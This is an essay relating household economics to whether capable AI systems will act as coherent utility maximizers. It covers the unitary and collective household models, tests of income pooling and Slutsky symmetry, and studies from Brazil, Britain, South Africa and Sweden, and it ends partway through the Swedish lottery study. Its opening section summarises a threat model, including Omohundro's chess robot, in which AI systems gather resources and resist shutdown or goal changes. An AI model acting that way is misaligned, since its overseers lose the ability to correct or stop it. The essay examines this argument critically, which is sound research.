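# Household Economics as Evidence on Whether Efficient Groups Act Like a Single Agent, and What It Implies for AI Systems

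## Why households matter to the question of coherent AI

Household economics is the study of how people who live together earn money, divide it and decide how to use it. For much of the twentieth century, economists treated a household as one decision-maker with one set of wants. Since the 1980s, many have instead used models in which each person has their own wants and the household's choices result from some settlement between them.

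That change bears on whether very capable AI systems will be *coherent*, meaning that each will act as if it pursued one consistent goal. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, often expect that they will. This expectation comes mostly from an argument, not from observing AI systems. The argument is that anything that acts otherwise will throw away things it values, and a capable system won't do that. But a family whose members want different things, and who still manage their affairs without waste, looks like a counterexample. Whether it is one depends on details that economists have debated for decades.

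### The basic concepts

A *preference* is a disposition to choose one thing over another. Someone who takes pineapple pizza when mushroom costs the same prefers pineapple. A *utility function* gives every option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers, such as 1 for mushroom, 2 for pineapple and 3 for onion. Doubling all the numbers doesn't change what the person picks, as Yudkowsky points out in his 2017 introduction, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The person also doesn't need to have any numbers in mind.

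*Expected utility* extends the idea to choices with uncertain results. It is the average utility of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a commuter assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 0 to getting soaked, and 7 to carrying the umbrella in any weather. With a 20% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 8, which is more than 7, so the commuter leaves it. With a 40% chance, the expected utility drops to 6, so the commuter takes it.

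Not every set of preferences fits a utility function. Yudkowsky imagines a diner choosing pizza who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because onion's number would have to be both higher and lower than mushroom's. The diner is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The diner then accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion and another from onion to mushroom, and ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts even though together they leave it with a sure loss.

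A *dominated plan* is one that is worse than another available plan by the agent's own preferences. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, but she could have kept all 8 apples and the orange by not trading. However much she likes oranges, she has done worse than she could have, as long as apples are worth anything to her.

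For groups, the matching idea is *Pareto efficiency*. An arrangement is Pareto efficient if no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose Sam hates ironing and doesn't mind cooking, and Rosa hates cooking and doesn't mind ironing, but Sam irons and Rosa cooks. Both would be better off if they swapped, so the arrangement is inefficient. An efficient arrangement can still be unfair. If Rosa spends every spare pound on herself, that can be efficient, because any pound that goes to Sam has to come from her. A couple therefore has many efficient arrangements to pick from, and we can't predict which one they will pick just from knowing that it will be efficient.

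### The coherence argument

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the argument in order to attack it, and his version is a clear one. With the prediction that usually follows added as a last step, it runs:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated plans.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated plans.
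3. So sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they maximized expected utility.
4. Systems that act this way are likely to pursue goals, to gather power and resources, and to resist anyone who tries to shut them down or change their goals.

The mathematics behind step 1 comes from economists' standard theory of choice. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the classical theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which applies to an agent that chooses between gambles and meets four conditions: it can compare any two gambles, its preferences never run in a circle, small changes in probability never flip its preferences abruptly, and mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two it prefers. For any such agent, there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The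 theorem doesn't mention losing money. People who make the coherence argument add money pumps to show how an agent that breaks one of the conditions could trade its way to a loss. Thornley denies that this works for the first condition, that the agent can compare any two gambles, and so rejects step 1.

The case for step 2 is that agents are under pressure to remove inconsistencies in their preferences. In *AGI-08 Talk*, given in 2008, Omohundro (2009) described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, so it drives in circles, wasting time and energy. Rivals have an incentive to find such inconsistencies and make money from them, which pushes the agent to remove them. Natural selection works on animals in much the same way. But competitors only punish the weaknesses they have already found. Omohundro expected an AI system that could examine and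 rewrite itself to also remove weaknesses that nobody was exploiting yet, as long as this didn't take too many resources.

Levine is more cautious, saying that competition may select over time for agents that a utility function describes well, even if nobody designed them to have one. He adds that developers mostly train AI agents by reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's actions with a numerical reward and so builds an objective into training. He also notes that an agent trained this way does not necessarily adopt the reward as its own goal. His main reservation is that maximizing expected utility exactly, over all the ways the future might go, takes far more computing power than any real agent has, so we should expect an approximation at most.

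Step 4 is the reason people worry. Omohundro's example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It can't play once it is switched off, so it would try to stop people from switching it off. It would also try to get more computers and energy, because they would help it play more games. The robot wouldn't need malice, or even a dangerous goal, to do any of this.

The argument probably became popular because it offered a way to predict the behavior of AI systems that nobody had built yet, using almost no information about them. Omohundro told his audience that he did not care whether a system ran on neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, since the same pressures would act on all of them. If he is right, the prediction holds even for designs that no one has thought of. But because the argument is meant to cover every design, a single clear counterexample to step 1, of any kind,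 would seriously weaken it.

### From single agents to groups

All four steps are about "an agent", but it isn't obvious what counts as one. A company owns things, signs contracts and makes plans, and so does a married couple. Each is a *composite agent*, a system whose parts have their own preferences. Omohundro mentioned such systems briefly. He thought they often behave irrationally because two or more of their parts, though individually rational, are in conflict.

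Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, drew a different lesson from an imagined committee of two that orders pizza and changes an order only if both agree. One member wants pepperoni and the other wants mushroom, so the committee keeps whichever pizza it already has. No utility function over pizzas describes this. The committee doesn't rank either topping above the other, and it isn't indifferent either, since it would then swap freely in both directions. Yet nobody can pump it for money, because it never pays for a series of trades that ends with the pizza it started with. Wentworth thought financial markets were like this too. What a market as a whole will hold depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and that changes as they trade.

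Households are a good place to look for composite agents that do without a single utility function and don't suffer for it. Unlike a pizza committee, which is a thought experiment, households exist in great numbers, and economists have detailed records of what they earn and buy.

### Two models of the household

In the *unitary model*, a household chooses as if it maximized one fixed utility function. Jayachandran and Voena (2025), in *Women's Power in the Household*, describe several ways this could happen. The members might want the same things, or a benevolent head might decide for everyone, as Gary Becker suggested in 1974. The family might also reach a consensus that doesn't change with prices or anyone's income, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1956 and thought less unrealistic than a single ruler of the family. Whichever explanation is true, the model implies *income pooling*, which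 means that only the household's total income affects its choices, not who receives it. Economists can test this. If the government moves a monthly payment from the father's bank account to the mother's and the total stays the same, what the household buys should not change.

The *collective model* replaces the single utility function with separate preferences for each member, but still assumes that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could help one member without hurting another. The members might reach that outcome by bargaining, taking turns or following custom, and the economist doesn't need to know which. The model also includes a balance of influence between the members, which economists measure with "Pareto weights" and which can shift. The mother who now receives the monthly payment may have more say than before, so the shopping may change even though the family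 is no richer.

Not all economists assume that households are efficient. *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, a 2017 survey by Chiappori and Mazzocco, discusses the collective model alongside noncooperative models, in which each member does what is best for themselves given what the others are doing. Couples who act this way waste resources. For example, each partner counts only their own benefit from repairing the boiler, so it may stay broken even when a shared repair would leave both better off.

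### Three claims, and why the case needs all of them

The household counterexample is really three claims:

1. The household does not maximize one utility function.
2. It wastes nothing between its members.
3. Nobody exploits it.

A household that fits the collective model but fails the unitary one shows only the first two of these, since neither model includes the third. They are easy to conflate because such a household seems to show all three.

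The first claim has to be that no *fixed* utility function over the things a household consumes accounts for its choices, because any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can change over time. Bales (2023) illustrates this in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* with someone who swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. This person may simply like bananas best at one o'clock, carrots best at two and apples best at three. If preferences can change like this, learning that an agent maximizes utility tells us nothing about what it will do. The unitary model assumes a fixed function, so evidence against the model supports the claim. Jayachandran and Voena report a large body of evidence that it matters who in a household earns the income.

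If the first claim is false, the household is just another agent with a utility function, not a counterexample. If the second is false, the critic of the coherence argument is in a worse position. An inefficient household follows a dominated plan, one that every member could agree to improve on. Step 1 would lead us to expect this from an agent without a single utility function, so the household would become an example in the argument's favor. The evidence is less favorable to this second claim. Jayachandran and Voena cite field studies and laboratory experiments that found inefficiency, and they observe that it tends to get worse when decisions stretch over time or involve risk.

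The third claim is separate because a household can be efficient every day and still lose over a month. Suppose influence in a couple follows the latest paycheck. One week he is paid, and they sell her bicycle to a dealer for £90. The next week she is paid, and they buy it back for £100. Each choice may have been efficient at the time, given who had more say, but they end up with the same bicycle and £10 less. A study that tests only for waste at one moment would miss this loss. Whether a household that is efficient in the economists' sense can lose money this way depends on how its members plan ahead.

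"Nobody exploits it" can also have a weak meaning, that nobody does, or a strong one, that nobody could. Bales gives the example of company boards that decide by majority vote. Three directors can each have consistent preferences while the majority prefers plan X to plan Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. In theory, such a board is a money pump. Since companies in highly competitive markets still vote this way, Bales infers that the weakness must cost them little in practice, or that majority voting has benefits that outweigh it. An exploiter would have to know about the majority's circular preferences, want to exploit them, and have the right things to trade.

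The two readings bear on different steps of the argument. Step 1 is about what an agent is *liable* to do, so a household refutes it only if nobody could lead the household to a sure loss. Finding that nobody has tried doesn't refute step 1, but it does count against step 2. If exploitable groups get by for years without suffering for it, the pressure that is supposed to make AI systems coherent may be weak. An agent can also incur losses without anyone exploiting it, as Omohundro's driver does by wasting gasoline circling between three cities.

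Economists gathered this evidence for purposes unrelated to AI. *Individual-Level Inequality* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2026) uses the collective approach to study welfare, inequality and poverty among the individuals inside a household, which household totals hide. Jayachandran and Voena study what gives women more say at home in poorer countries, and whether children benefit. Governments have a practical interest too. Mexico's cash transfer program PROGRESA paid mothers from the start, partly because of economic research. One strength of this evidence is that nobody designed the studies to make coherence look good or bad.

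It also means that applying the results to AI requires a fairly long inference. The members of a household are human beings who often love each other, live under marriage and property law, and expect to be together for years. Nobody trains a household on a reward, and competition doesn't usually eliminate households that plan badly. An AI system made up of several agents may have none of the ties that help a family avoid waste, and may face far more pressure to become consistent. A household could still refute step 1 as a general claim about agents, since one good counterexample is enough. But to predict that AI systems will behave like households, someone would also have to show that the same conditions hold for AI systems.

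## How an efficient household can fail to maximize one utility function

Economists once had respectable reasons to think that a household has a single utility function, and Samuelson and Becker gave the two best-known. Each described a kind of family that would choose as one person does, but both kinds are rather special cases.

### Two ways a family could act as one person

*The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) describes Samuelson's 1956 proposal, in which family members have their own preferences and the family ranks outcomes with a welfare function, a formula that combines the members' utilities into one number. The simplest version is a weighted sum, such as 0.6 times her utility plus 0.4 times his. If the family always moves money between its members to make this number as high as possible, its total purchases look like those of a single consumer.

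For this to work, the formula has to stay the same when prices change or when one member starts to earn more than the other. The formula fixes how much each person's wellbeing counts, not each person's share of the money. If heating becomes more expensive and one member feels the cold badly, the family may have to give that person a bigger share than before. Becker complained that Samuelson hadn't explained how a family would come to agree on such a formula.

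Becker's own explanation doesn't require the members to agree. It assumes that one member, the "head", controls most of the money, cares about the others and gives some to each of them. According to Becker's *rotten kid theorem*, even a selfish child will then try to maximize the family's total income. For example, suppose a father likes to split money equally with his daughter, and they have £100 between them, so each ends up with £50. If she does something that costs her £5 and brings him £15, their total rises to £110 and he gives her enough to leave her with £55. She therefore has a purely selfish reason to do it.

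The Rotten Kid Theorem works when only money is at stake. When family members also care about things like leisure or quiet, it needs *transferable utility*, which means that an extra pound always adds as much to one member's utility as it would to another's. *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 1989) shows with examples that the theorem fails without it.

A story of Becker's shows how this failure can arise. A husband likes to read in bed, but the lamp keeps his wife awake. He controls the money and is generous to her. While he is out, an electrician offers to disable the lamp permanently. Becker thought that even a selfish wife would refuse, because her husband would be worse off and would cut his gifts until she was worse off too. But losing the lamp can also change how much of his own happiness the husband has to give up to make her happier. If he has to give up less, he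 may leave her better off than before, and then she should accept.

The theorem can also fail when choices span more than one period. A child who expects her parents to help her more if she is poor later has a reason to save too little now. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) proves the result under a weaker condition on the members' utilities, but adds the assumption that the head treats the children's utilities as substitutes for one another.

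Where transferable utility does hold, a family member's influence can affect how the family splits its spending money but not what else it buys. Suppose a couple maximized a weighted sum that counted her utility slightly more than his. Every pound moved from him to her would add as much to her utility as it took from his, so the sum would rise, and they would keep moving pounds until he had no spending money left. If both have spending money, the weights must therefore be equal, whatever prices and incomes are. Becker's conditions thus imply the fixed weights that Samuelson assumed. Browning and his coauthors find it hard to believe that wages, prices and outside circumstances would never affect whose wishes count for more, and they attribute the unitary model's popularity to its convenience.

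### The collective model

In papers of 1988 and 1992, Pierre-André Chiappori dropped the fixed weights and kept only the assumption that the household wastes nothing. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, developed the theory further. In a couple with members A and B, the household chooses whatever makes the following sum as large as possible, out of everything it can afford:

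m·uA + (1 − m)·uB

Here uA and uB are the two members' utilities, and m is A's Pareto weight, which ranges from 0 (B is a dictator) to 1 (A is a dictator).

The weighted sum that an efficient couple maximizes reflects a trade-off between the two members' utilities. Every efficient outcome is the best affordable outcome for B, given some guaranteed level of utility for A. As the guarantee rises, the best that B can get falls, and these pairs of utilities form a curve called the *Pareto frontier*. Its slope at any point is the amount of utility B must give up for A to gain a little more. The weighted sum also trades one member's utility for the other's at a rate that depends on m, and the sum is highest where that rate equals the slope. Picking a weight therefore amounts to picking a point on the frontier, as long as the frontier bulges outward, which it does on the usual assumption that each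 extra pound matters less to a person than the one before.

Nobody supposes that couples do this calculation. But however they decide, if the result is efficient, some value of m describes it.

The weight can depend on prices, total spending and distribution factors, such as each partner's share of the income or the divorce laws. But the same circumstances must always produce the same weight. Otherwise the model would rule out almost no behavior, for the same reason that Bales's fruit swapper can count as a utility maximizer if its preferences may change every hour. The collective model is testable because the household's utility function, though it changes, moves only along a single line from B's preferences to A's.

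The weight also can't depend on what the members choose. Suppose each partner's influence rises with their earnings, and both can earn more by working longer. Each works extra hours to gain influence, the gains cancel out, and both are more tired than they want to be. Both would be better off if they cut their hours together and kept the weight the same. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2004), in *Collective and unitary models*, raise this objection to a model by Kaushik Basu and note that weights that depend on choices typically lead to waste.

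If m never changes, the unitary model holds. The utility of any basket of goods can be defined as the largest value the weighted sum can reach when the basket is divided between A and B. With m fixed, this is one fixed utility function over baskets, and the household maximizes it. So an efficient household can differ from a single agent only because m changes.

### One budget, two efficient baskets

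Suppose A drinks only coffee and B drinks only tea. Their utilities are uA = log a and uB = log b, where a and b are the amounts of coffee and tea. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. Both drinks cost £1 a unit, the couple has £100 to spend, and m is A's share of the household's income.

The couple therefore maximizes m·log a + (1 − m)·log b, with a + b = 100. At the best split, the last pound spent on coffee adds as much to the sum as the last pound spent on tea. That means m/a = (1 − m)/b, so a = 100m and b = 100(1 − m). The couple buys 30 units of coffee and 70 of tea if A earns 30% of the income, but 70 of coffee and 30 of tea if A earns 70%.

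Both baskets are efficient. The couple spends the whole £100 either way, so more coffee for A would mean less tea for B. But the prices and the budget are the same both times, so a single agent with a fixed utility function would have no reason to switch. Indifference could explain the switch only if the agent were indifferent among the baskets for every income share, and then we could not use its utility function to predict what it buys.

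### What moves the weight

This example violates income pooling but not every prediction of the unitary model. The other main prediction is *Slutsky symmetry*. Suppose the price of tea rises and the household receives enough money to make up for its lost purchasing power. The change in its coffee purchases should equal the change in its tea purchases when the price of coffee rises by the same amount, again with compensation. For a single consumer, this holds because both effects are second derivatives of one function, the lowest cost of reaching a given level of utility, and the order of differentiation doesn't matter.

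The coffee and tea couple satisfies this condition. If A's income share stays at 30%, then however prices move, the couple buys just what a single person maximizing 0.3·log a + 0.7·log b would buy. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene would classify such a household as unitary, with a utility function that depends on a distribution factor, though they acknowledge that many researchers would not. They separate four cases, shown here with income shares as the distribution factor:

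| What moves the weight | Income pooling | Slutsky symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| Prices, total spending and income shares | Fails | Fails |
| Prices and total spending only | Holds | Fails |
| Income shares only | Fails | Holds |
| Nothing | Holds | Holds |

They could hardly imagine a real household in the second row. Most empirical work had assumed the third row, usually because researchers believed that no ordinary utility function could describe a household in that row.

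A household that violates symmetry is a stronger counterexample to the coherence argument than one in the third row. Even when income shares don't change, no fixed utility function over its purchases can account for how it responds to prices. Someone defending the argument could say that a household in the third row is an ordinary agent whose tastes depend on who earns what, as a person's tastes might depend on the weather, so it has a utility function at any given time but a different one after a raise.

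The weight can also change without affecting what the household buys. If both partners would spend an extra pound in the same way, moving money from one to the other leaves the household's total purchases unchanged. Those purchases could look like one person's even if the partners disagreed bitterly over who should get more.

### How a moving weight changes responses to prices

With only two goods, symmetry can't fail, so let B like cake as much as tea. B's utility, uB, is now half the log of tea plus half the log of cake. Everything costs £1 a unit, the budget is £100 and m is 0.5, so the couple buys 50 units of coffee, 25 of tea and 25 of cake.

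This time, let the weight respond to prices. A 1% rise in the price of tea raises m by 0.001, and a 1% rise in the price of coffee lowers it by 0.001. Perhaps each partner could threaten to leave, and expensive tea makes living alone less attractive to B. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the price of cake has no effect on m.

Suppose the price of tea rises by 1% and the couple receives 25p, just enough to afford the old basket. If m stayed at 0.5, they would buy 0.125 more units of coffee. But m rises by 0.001, which adds another 0.1, for a total of 0.225. Suppose instead that the price of coffee rises by 1% and they receive 50p. With m fixed, they would buy 0.125 more units of tea, the same number as before. But m falls by 0.001, so B has 10p more to spend and puts half of it into tea, for a total of 0.175. A single utility maximizer would have increased its purchases by the same number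 of units in both cases.

The same steps work for any number of goods, as Browning, Chiappori and Weiss show:

1. Hold the weight fixed. The household then has a fixed utility function, so its compensated responses to prices form a symmetric matrix, Σ. (A matrix is a table of numbers. This one has a row for each good and a column for each price.)
2. Let the weight move. A compensated rise in price j changes the weight by some amount vⱼ, and a change in the weight changes purchases of good i at some rate dᵢ. The effect that runs through the weight is therefore dᵢ times vⱼ.
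3. Add the two together. The responses that economists can observe form the matrix S, whose entry for good i and price j is σᵢⱼ + dᵢvⱼ, where σᵢⱼ is the entry in Σ.

For the coffee, tea and cake couple, these are the effects that run through the weight, in units bought:

| | Coffee price up 1% | Tea price up 1% | Cake price up 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee bought | −0.10 | +0.10 | 0 |
| Tea bought | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |
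| Cake bought | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The tea and cake rows are both the coffee row multiplied by −½. The *rank* of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows from which we can build the rest by scaling and adding, so this matrix has rank one. Even if a couple buys a thousand goods, their matrix of price responses is a symmetric matrix plus a matrix of rank at most one, because there is only one weight that can change.

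Economists can observe S but not its two parts separately, so they subtract from S its mirror image S′, in which the rows and columns are swapped. The symmetric part cancels out, leaving a matrix with entries dᵢvⱼ − vᵢdⱼ. This matrix is built from just two lists of numbers, d and v, so its rank is at most two.

Whether that rules anything out depends on the number of goods. In S − S′, each entry is the negative of its mirror image, so the rank is always even. Raising all prices by the same percentage, with compensation, doesn't change what the household buys, so with n goods the rank is at most n − 1. With two goods, the rank must therefore be zero, which is why symmetry couldn't fail without the cake. With three or four goods, the rank can't exceed two, so every household passes. A couple can fail the test only with five or more goods, when the rank could reach four. In Browning and Chiappori's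 Canadian data, couples violated ordinary symmetry but not the collective conditions.

### Two influences acting through one weight

Many surveys compare households at a single time, when all face much the same prices, so economists can't use price responses, but they can still compare the effects of distribution factors. *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors* (Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori, 2006) works out exactly what efficiency implies in this case. By definition, a distribution factor changes neither the budget nor anyone's preferences, so it can affect purchases only by moving the weight. If one factor moves the weight twice as much as another, it must have twice the effect on every good.

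In the couple above, raising m by 0.02 shifts £2 from B to A. Coffee purchases rise by 2 units, and tea and cake fall by 1 each. Suppose a rise in A's share of income has these effects, (2, −1, −1), and a new divorce law that favors A has effects (4, −2, −2). The couple passes the test, because the law's effect on each good is twice that of the rise in income share.

Suppose the law's effects were (4, 1, −5) instead. They still add up to zero, so the couple stays within its budget. But the law's effect on coffee is twice that of the income share, its effect on cake is five times as large, and its effect on tea has the opposite sign. Changing a single weight could not produce both patterns. The couple might be wasting something. The law might also have changed what A and B want as well as how much weight each person's wants get, in which case it wasn't a true distribution factor. Or a third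 person may have a say in the decisions.

An equivalent test compares households that have the same budget, similar tastes, and the same coffee purchases. If they are efficient, they must also have the same m, so any remaining difference in their distribution factors should not affect how much tea or cake they buy. Bourguignon and colleagues expect this version to detect violations better, partly because economists can run it on one good at a time. If economists also know that one factor favors A and another favors B, as they might in a bargaining model, the two factors must change an efficient household's purchases of every good in opposite directions.

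This comparison requires at least two distribution factors. With only one, any pattern of purchases is consistent with efficiency unless economists assume more about what people want or who consumes what. Economists also need distribution factors to tell the two models apart in these surveys, because if the weight depended only on total income, the household would look unitary until prices changed.

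Data that include price changes allow a further check. Every column of the table above is a multiple of (2, −1, −1), the pattern that a shift in A's income share produces. So, apart from its ordinary effects, the price of tea should change what the household buys in the same proportions as a divorce law does. Without the collective model, it would be hard to see why we should expect this.

### A wasteful couple that passes the tests

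A household that passes these tests might still be inefficient. Chiappori and Ekeland (2005), in *Characterizing Group Behavior*, proved that the condition on S is sufficient as well as necessary, at least near any given set of prices. If a smooth pattern of purchases meets the condition, some possible efficient group would make those purchases. Economists who see only prices and total purchases therefore can't get a stricter condition without further assumptions. But the efficient group that fits the data may have quite different preferences from the household's actual members.

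In an example from *The Economics of the Family*, with the amounts scaled up here, A and B earn £60 each and decide separately how much to pay toward their shared heating. Each one's utility is their own spending money multiplied by the total spent on heating. Each pays £20, which leaves them with £40 of heating, £40 of spending money each, and a utility of 1,600 each. If each had paid £30, they would have had £60 of heating, £30 of spending money each, and a utility of 1,800 each. Their separate decisions are therefore wasteful, as in the example of the couple with the broken boiler.

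Yet this couple pools its income perfectly. If £10 of income moves from A to B, A pays £10 toward the heating and B pays £30, and their heating and spending money stay the same. As long as both contribute, they also spend a third of their total income on heating at any prices, as a single person with a suitable utility function would. They therefore pass the unitary tests, and also the collective tests, since the unitary model is a special case of the collective model. An economist would need to know A's and B's preferences as well as their purchases to see the waste.

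This kind of evidence therefore supports the counterexample's claim that the household has no fixed utility function over its purchases more strongly than its claim that the household wastes nothing. Failing the unitary tests is direct evidence for the first claim. Passing the collective tests is weaker evidence for the second, because it means only that the tests could have found waste and didn't.

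### Counting the decision makers

In a household of three, two weights can move freely, and the third is set by the requirement that they add up to one. Each free weight adds a rank-one matrix to the price responses. With k + 1 members, the sum of these matrices has rank at most k, and S − S′ has rank at most 2k. Chiappori and Ekeland therefore link how a household consumes to how many members it has.

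Economists can use this to find out whether children influence a household's choices. If the parents simply care about their teenage son, he affects those choices only through their preferences and there is still one weight, but if he has influence of his own, there are two. So if an efficient family's purchases violate the rank-one condition but satisfy the rank-two condition, somebody besides the parents has influence. Rejecting the rank-one condition by looking at S − S′ requires at least five goods, and rejecting the rank-two condition requires at least seven.

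The count is only a minimum, because two members whose weights affect what the household buys in the same way count as one. A family that satisfies the rank-one condition could therefore still have a teenager with a lot of influence. A household that satisfies ordinary symmetry might have a dictator, fixed weights, or members who want much the same things.

The tests also get weaker as the group grows, until they rule out nothing. The extra matrix for a group of n members can have rank n − 1, which is enough to account for any departure from symmetry when there are n goods. Chiappori and Ekeland proved that, apart from some exceptional cases, n efficient members could produce any smooth pattern of purchases of n goods that uses up the budget, at least near a given set of prices. With n − 1 members, the symmetry conditions still exclude nothing, but efficiency rules out some behavior, such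 as always buying more of whatever has become more expensive, even after compensation.

A family that buys thousands of goods is far from this limit. But economists usually sort purchases into a small number of categories, and other groups can be much larger than families. A committee of ten that divides its budget among ten categories could be efficient and still respond to prices in almost any way. Someone who saw only the committee's total spending in each category could not tell whether it was efficient.

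## Studies of who receives the money

To test income pooling, researchers need households that have the same total income and differ only in who receives it. In 1996, the economists Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak described the ideal test as an experiment that gives money to some husbands and some wives chosen at random. Early researchers had no such experiment, so they compared families in ordinary surveys.

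### Mothers' and fathers' income in Brazil

In *Intra-Household Resource Allocation*, Thomas (1990) asked whether extra income was associated with different outcomes depending on whether the mother or the father received it. He used a Brazilian survey from 1974–75 that covered more than 25,000 urban households. The outcomes were the family's calorie and protein intake, how many children the mother had borne, how many of them had survived, and the height and weight of the younger ones. He looked at unearned income, such as pensions, rent and returns on savings, because a wage is also the price of someone's time. If a mother gets a raise, an hour of cooking costs her more in lost pay, so the family may buy more ready meals, as it would if a single agent ran the whole household.

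The mother's unearned income affected nutrition four to seven times as much as the father's, and child survival almost twenty times as much. Thomas could reject the hypothesis that the two parents' incomes had equal effects on protein, births, survival and weight, but not on height. For calories, the result depended on whether he let the effect of income taper off as income rose.

These gaps are very large, but they may not be effects of who held the money. More than half of the women's unearned income came from pensions, and people often get a pension because they used to work. Women who chose to work may have been more ambitious for their children, or may have married men who were. Their children would then be healthier and more of the family's income would be in the mother's name, even if moving money from father to mother had no effect. Thomas acknowledged that unearned income probably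 reflects past decisions about work. When he used only income from property and savings, mothers' money still had a larger effect than fathers' on calories and protein, but the differences in the other four outcomes could no longer be distinguished from chance. Only about 5% of women had any such income.

Mismeasured income could also create a gap. If the survey recorded fathers' unearned income less accurately than mothers', the estimated effect of fathers' income would shrink toward zero by the same proportion for every outcome. The ratio of the mother's effect to the father's would then be the same for calories as for protein, and the same for births as for survival. Thomas's ratios ranged from about 4 to 18, but they were so imprecise that he couldn't reject equality within any pair of related outcomes. The error would have to be large to create a gap of this size, though.

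 For even a fourfold gap, at least three quarters of the variation in fathers' reported unearned income would have to be error.

### Changes in British benefits

A policy change can move money from one parent to the other without either of them choosing it. Before 1977, British families with children got a tax allowance, which usually raised the father's take-home pay. By 1979, the government had phased it out and replaced it with a cash payment to the mother. The sum was about 6% of an average family's spending, according to *British tax credit simplification, the intra-household distribution of income and family consumption* (Fisher, 2015).

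Lundberg, Pollak and Terence Wales found in 1997 that families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's after the change. Fisher reports that a later study by Ward-Batts put the rise for women's clothing at about 22% and the fall for men's at about 43%. Since the change reached all families at about the same time, something else about the late 1970s could have been responsible, such as fashion or the growing number of wives in paid work. But married couples without children, who didn't get the benefit, showed no similar shift, so any other explanation has to apply to parents and not to childless couples.

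Fisher studied a second British reform. Until 2003, the government usually paid tax credits for poorer working families through the father's wages. It then began to pay a large part of them to the children's main carer, who was the mother in 87% of couples. For a family with two children, this part came to about 8% of spending. In a sample of 3,757 couples with children, Fisher compared low-income couples, who were the most affected, with middle-income couples before and after the change.

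This time spending on clothing didn't change significantly for either sex, but spending on other things did. Relative to the middle-income couples, low-income couples cut their gambling by about a third and spent more on toys, musical instruments and especially home improvements. Fisher suggests that a man who thinks the relationship might end would rather have a holiday now than a better house he may not be living in later. He also thinks clothes had become too cheap to argue about, since their share of household spending had fallen from about 12% to 5%. With 14 kinds of spending tested, one or two could look significant by luck. Fisher also applied a correction for this, but a lenient one that tolerates about one false finding in five.

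If Fisher had looked only at clothing, as the first study of the 1970s reform did, he would have found no effect and might have concluded that British couples had started to pool their income.

### Grandmothers' pensions in South Africa

In the early 1990s, South Africa extended its old-age pension to most older Black people. The maximum payment was 370 rand a month, about twice the median income per person in rural areas. Women qualified at 60 and men at 65. Since grandparents often lived with their children and grandchildren, more than a quarter of Black children under five lived with a pensioner.

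Duflo (2003), in *Grandmothers and Granddaughters*, used a 1993 survey to study whether the pension's effect on children depended on which grandparent received it. Because families that include a grandparent tend to be poorer than other families, she compared children who lived with a woman old enough for the pension with children who lived with a woman slightly too young for it, and did the same for men. Her main measure was weight for height, which responds quickly to how well a child is eating.

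A woman's pension raised girls' weight for height by 1.19 standard deviations, enough to move a girl from the middle of a well-nourished population to above roughly 88% of it. A woman's pension had no significant effect on boys, and a man's pension had no significant effect on girls or boys.

This study is weaker evidence against income pooling than it looks, though economists often cite it for that purpose. The estimated effect of men's pensions on girls was so imprecise that its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one for women's pensions. The evidence against pooling depends on whether the two effects differ. In Duflo's direct test, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time, which falls short of the usual 5% standard. She got very similar results from a second method, based on height. A child's height depends on nutrition since birth, so younger children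 should have gained more from the new pensions. The similar results are reassuring, although the second method relies on the same survey and largely the same girls.

The pension also changed who lived together. Hamoudi and Thomas, in *Endogenous Coresidence and Program Incidence*, found that pensioners were more likely to live with adults who were shorter and less educated. A pension can't change an adult's height, so different relatives must have been living with the pensioners. If grandmothers and grandfathers attract different relatives, the children in their homes may differ for reasons unrelated to who spends the money. Duflo had anticipated this problem and repeated her analysis based on whether a child had a living grandparent of about pension age, wherever that grandparent lived. The effect of grandmothers on girls was still positive, but smaller and no longer statistically significant.

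In an earlier working paper, *Pension Income and the Well-being of Children and Grandchildren* (2005), Hamoudi and Thomas interpret the South African research as showing that households are not unitary. They also mention findings that working-age men in pensioners' homes did less paid work and that relatives elsewhere sent less money. These findings show that a pension also benefits people other than the pensioner. But a household that pooled its income might respond the same way, so the findings are evidence against pooling only if the response depends on which grandparent gets the pension.

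### Lottery winners in Sweden

A lottery comes closer to the ideal test, since it picks the winner at random from people with the same chance of winning. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) matched Swedish lottery players and their spouses to national earnings records. If couples pool their income, the effect of a prize on each partner's work should not depend on which of them wins it.

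Winning reduced the winner's earnings more than the spouse's. For every 100 kronor won, married winners earned 0.98 kronor less per year and their spouses earned 0.52 less, so a prize of a million kronor (about $140,000) lowered annual earnings by 9,800 kronor for the winner and 5,200 for the spouse.

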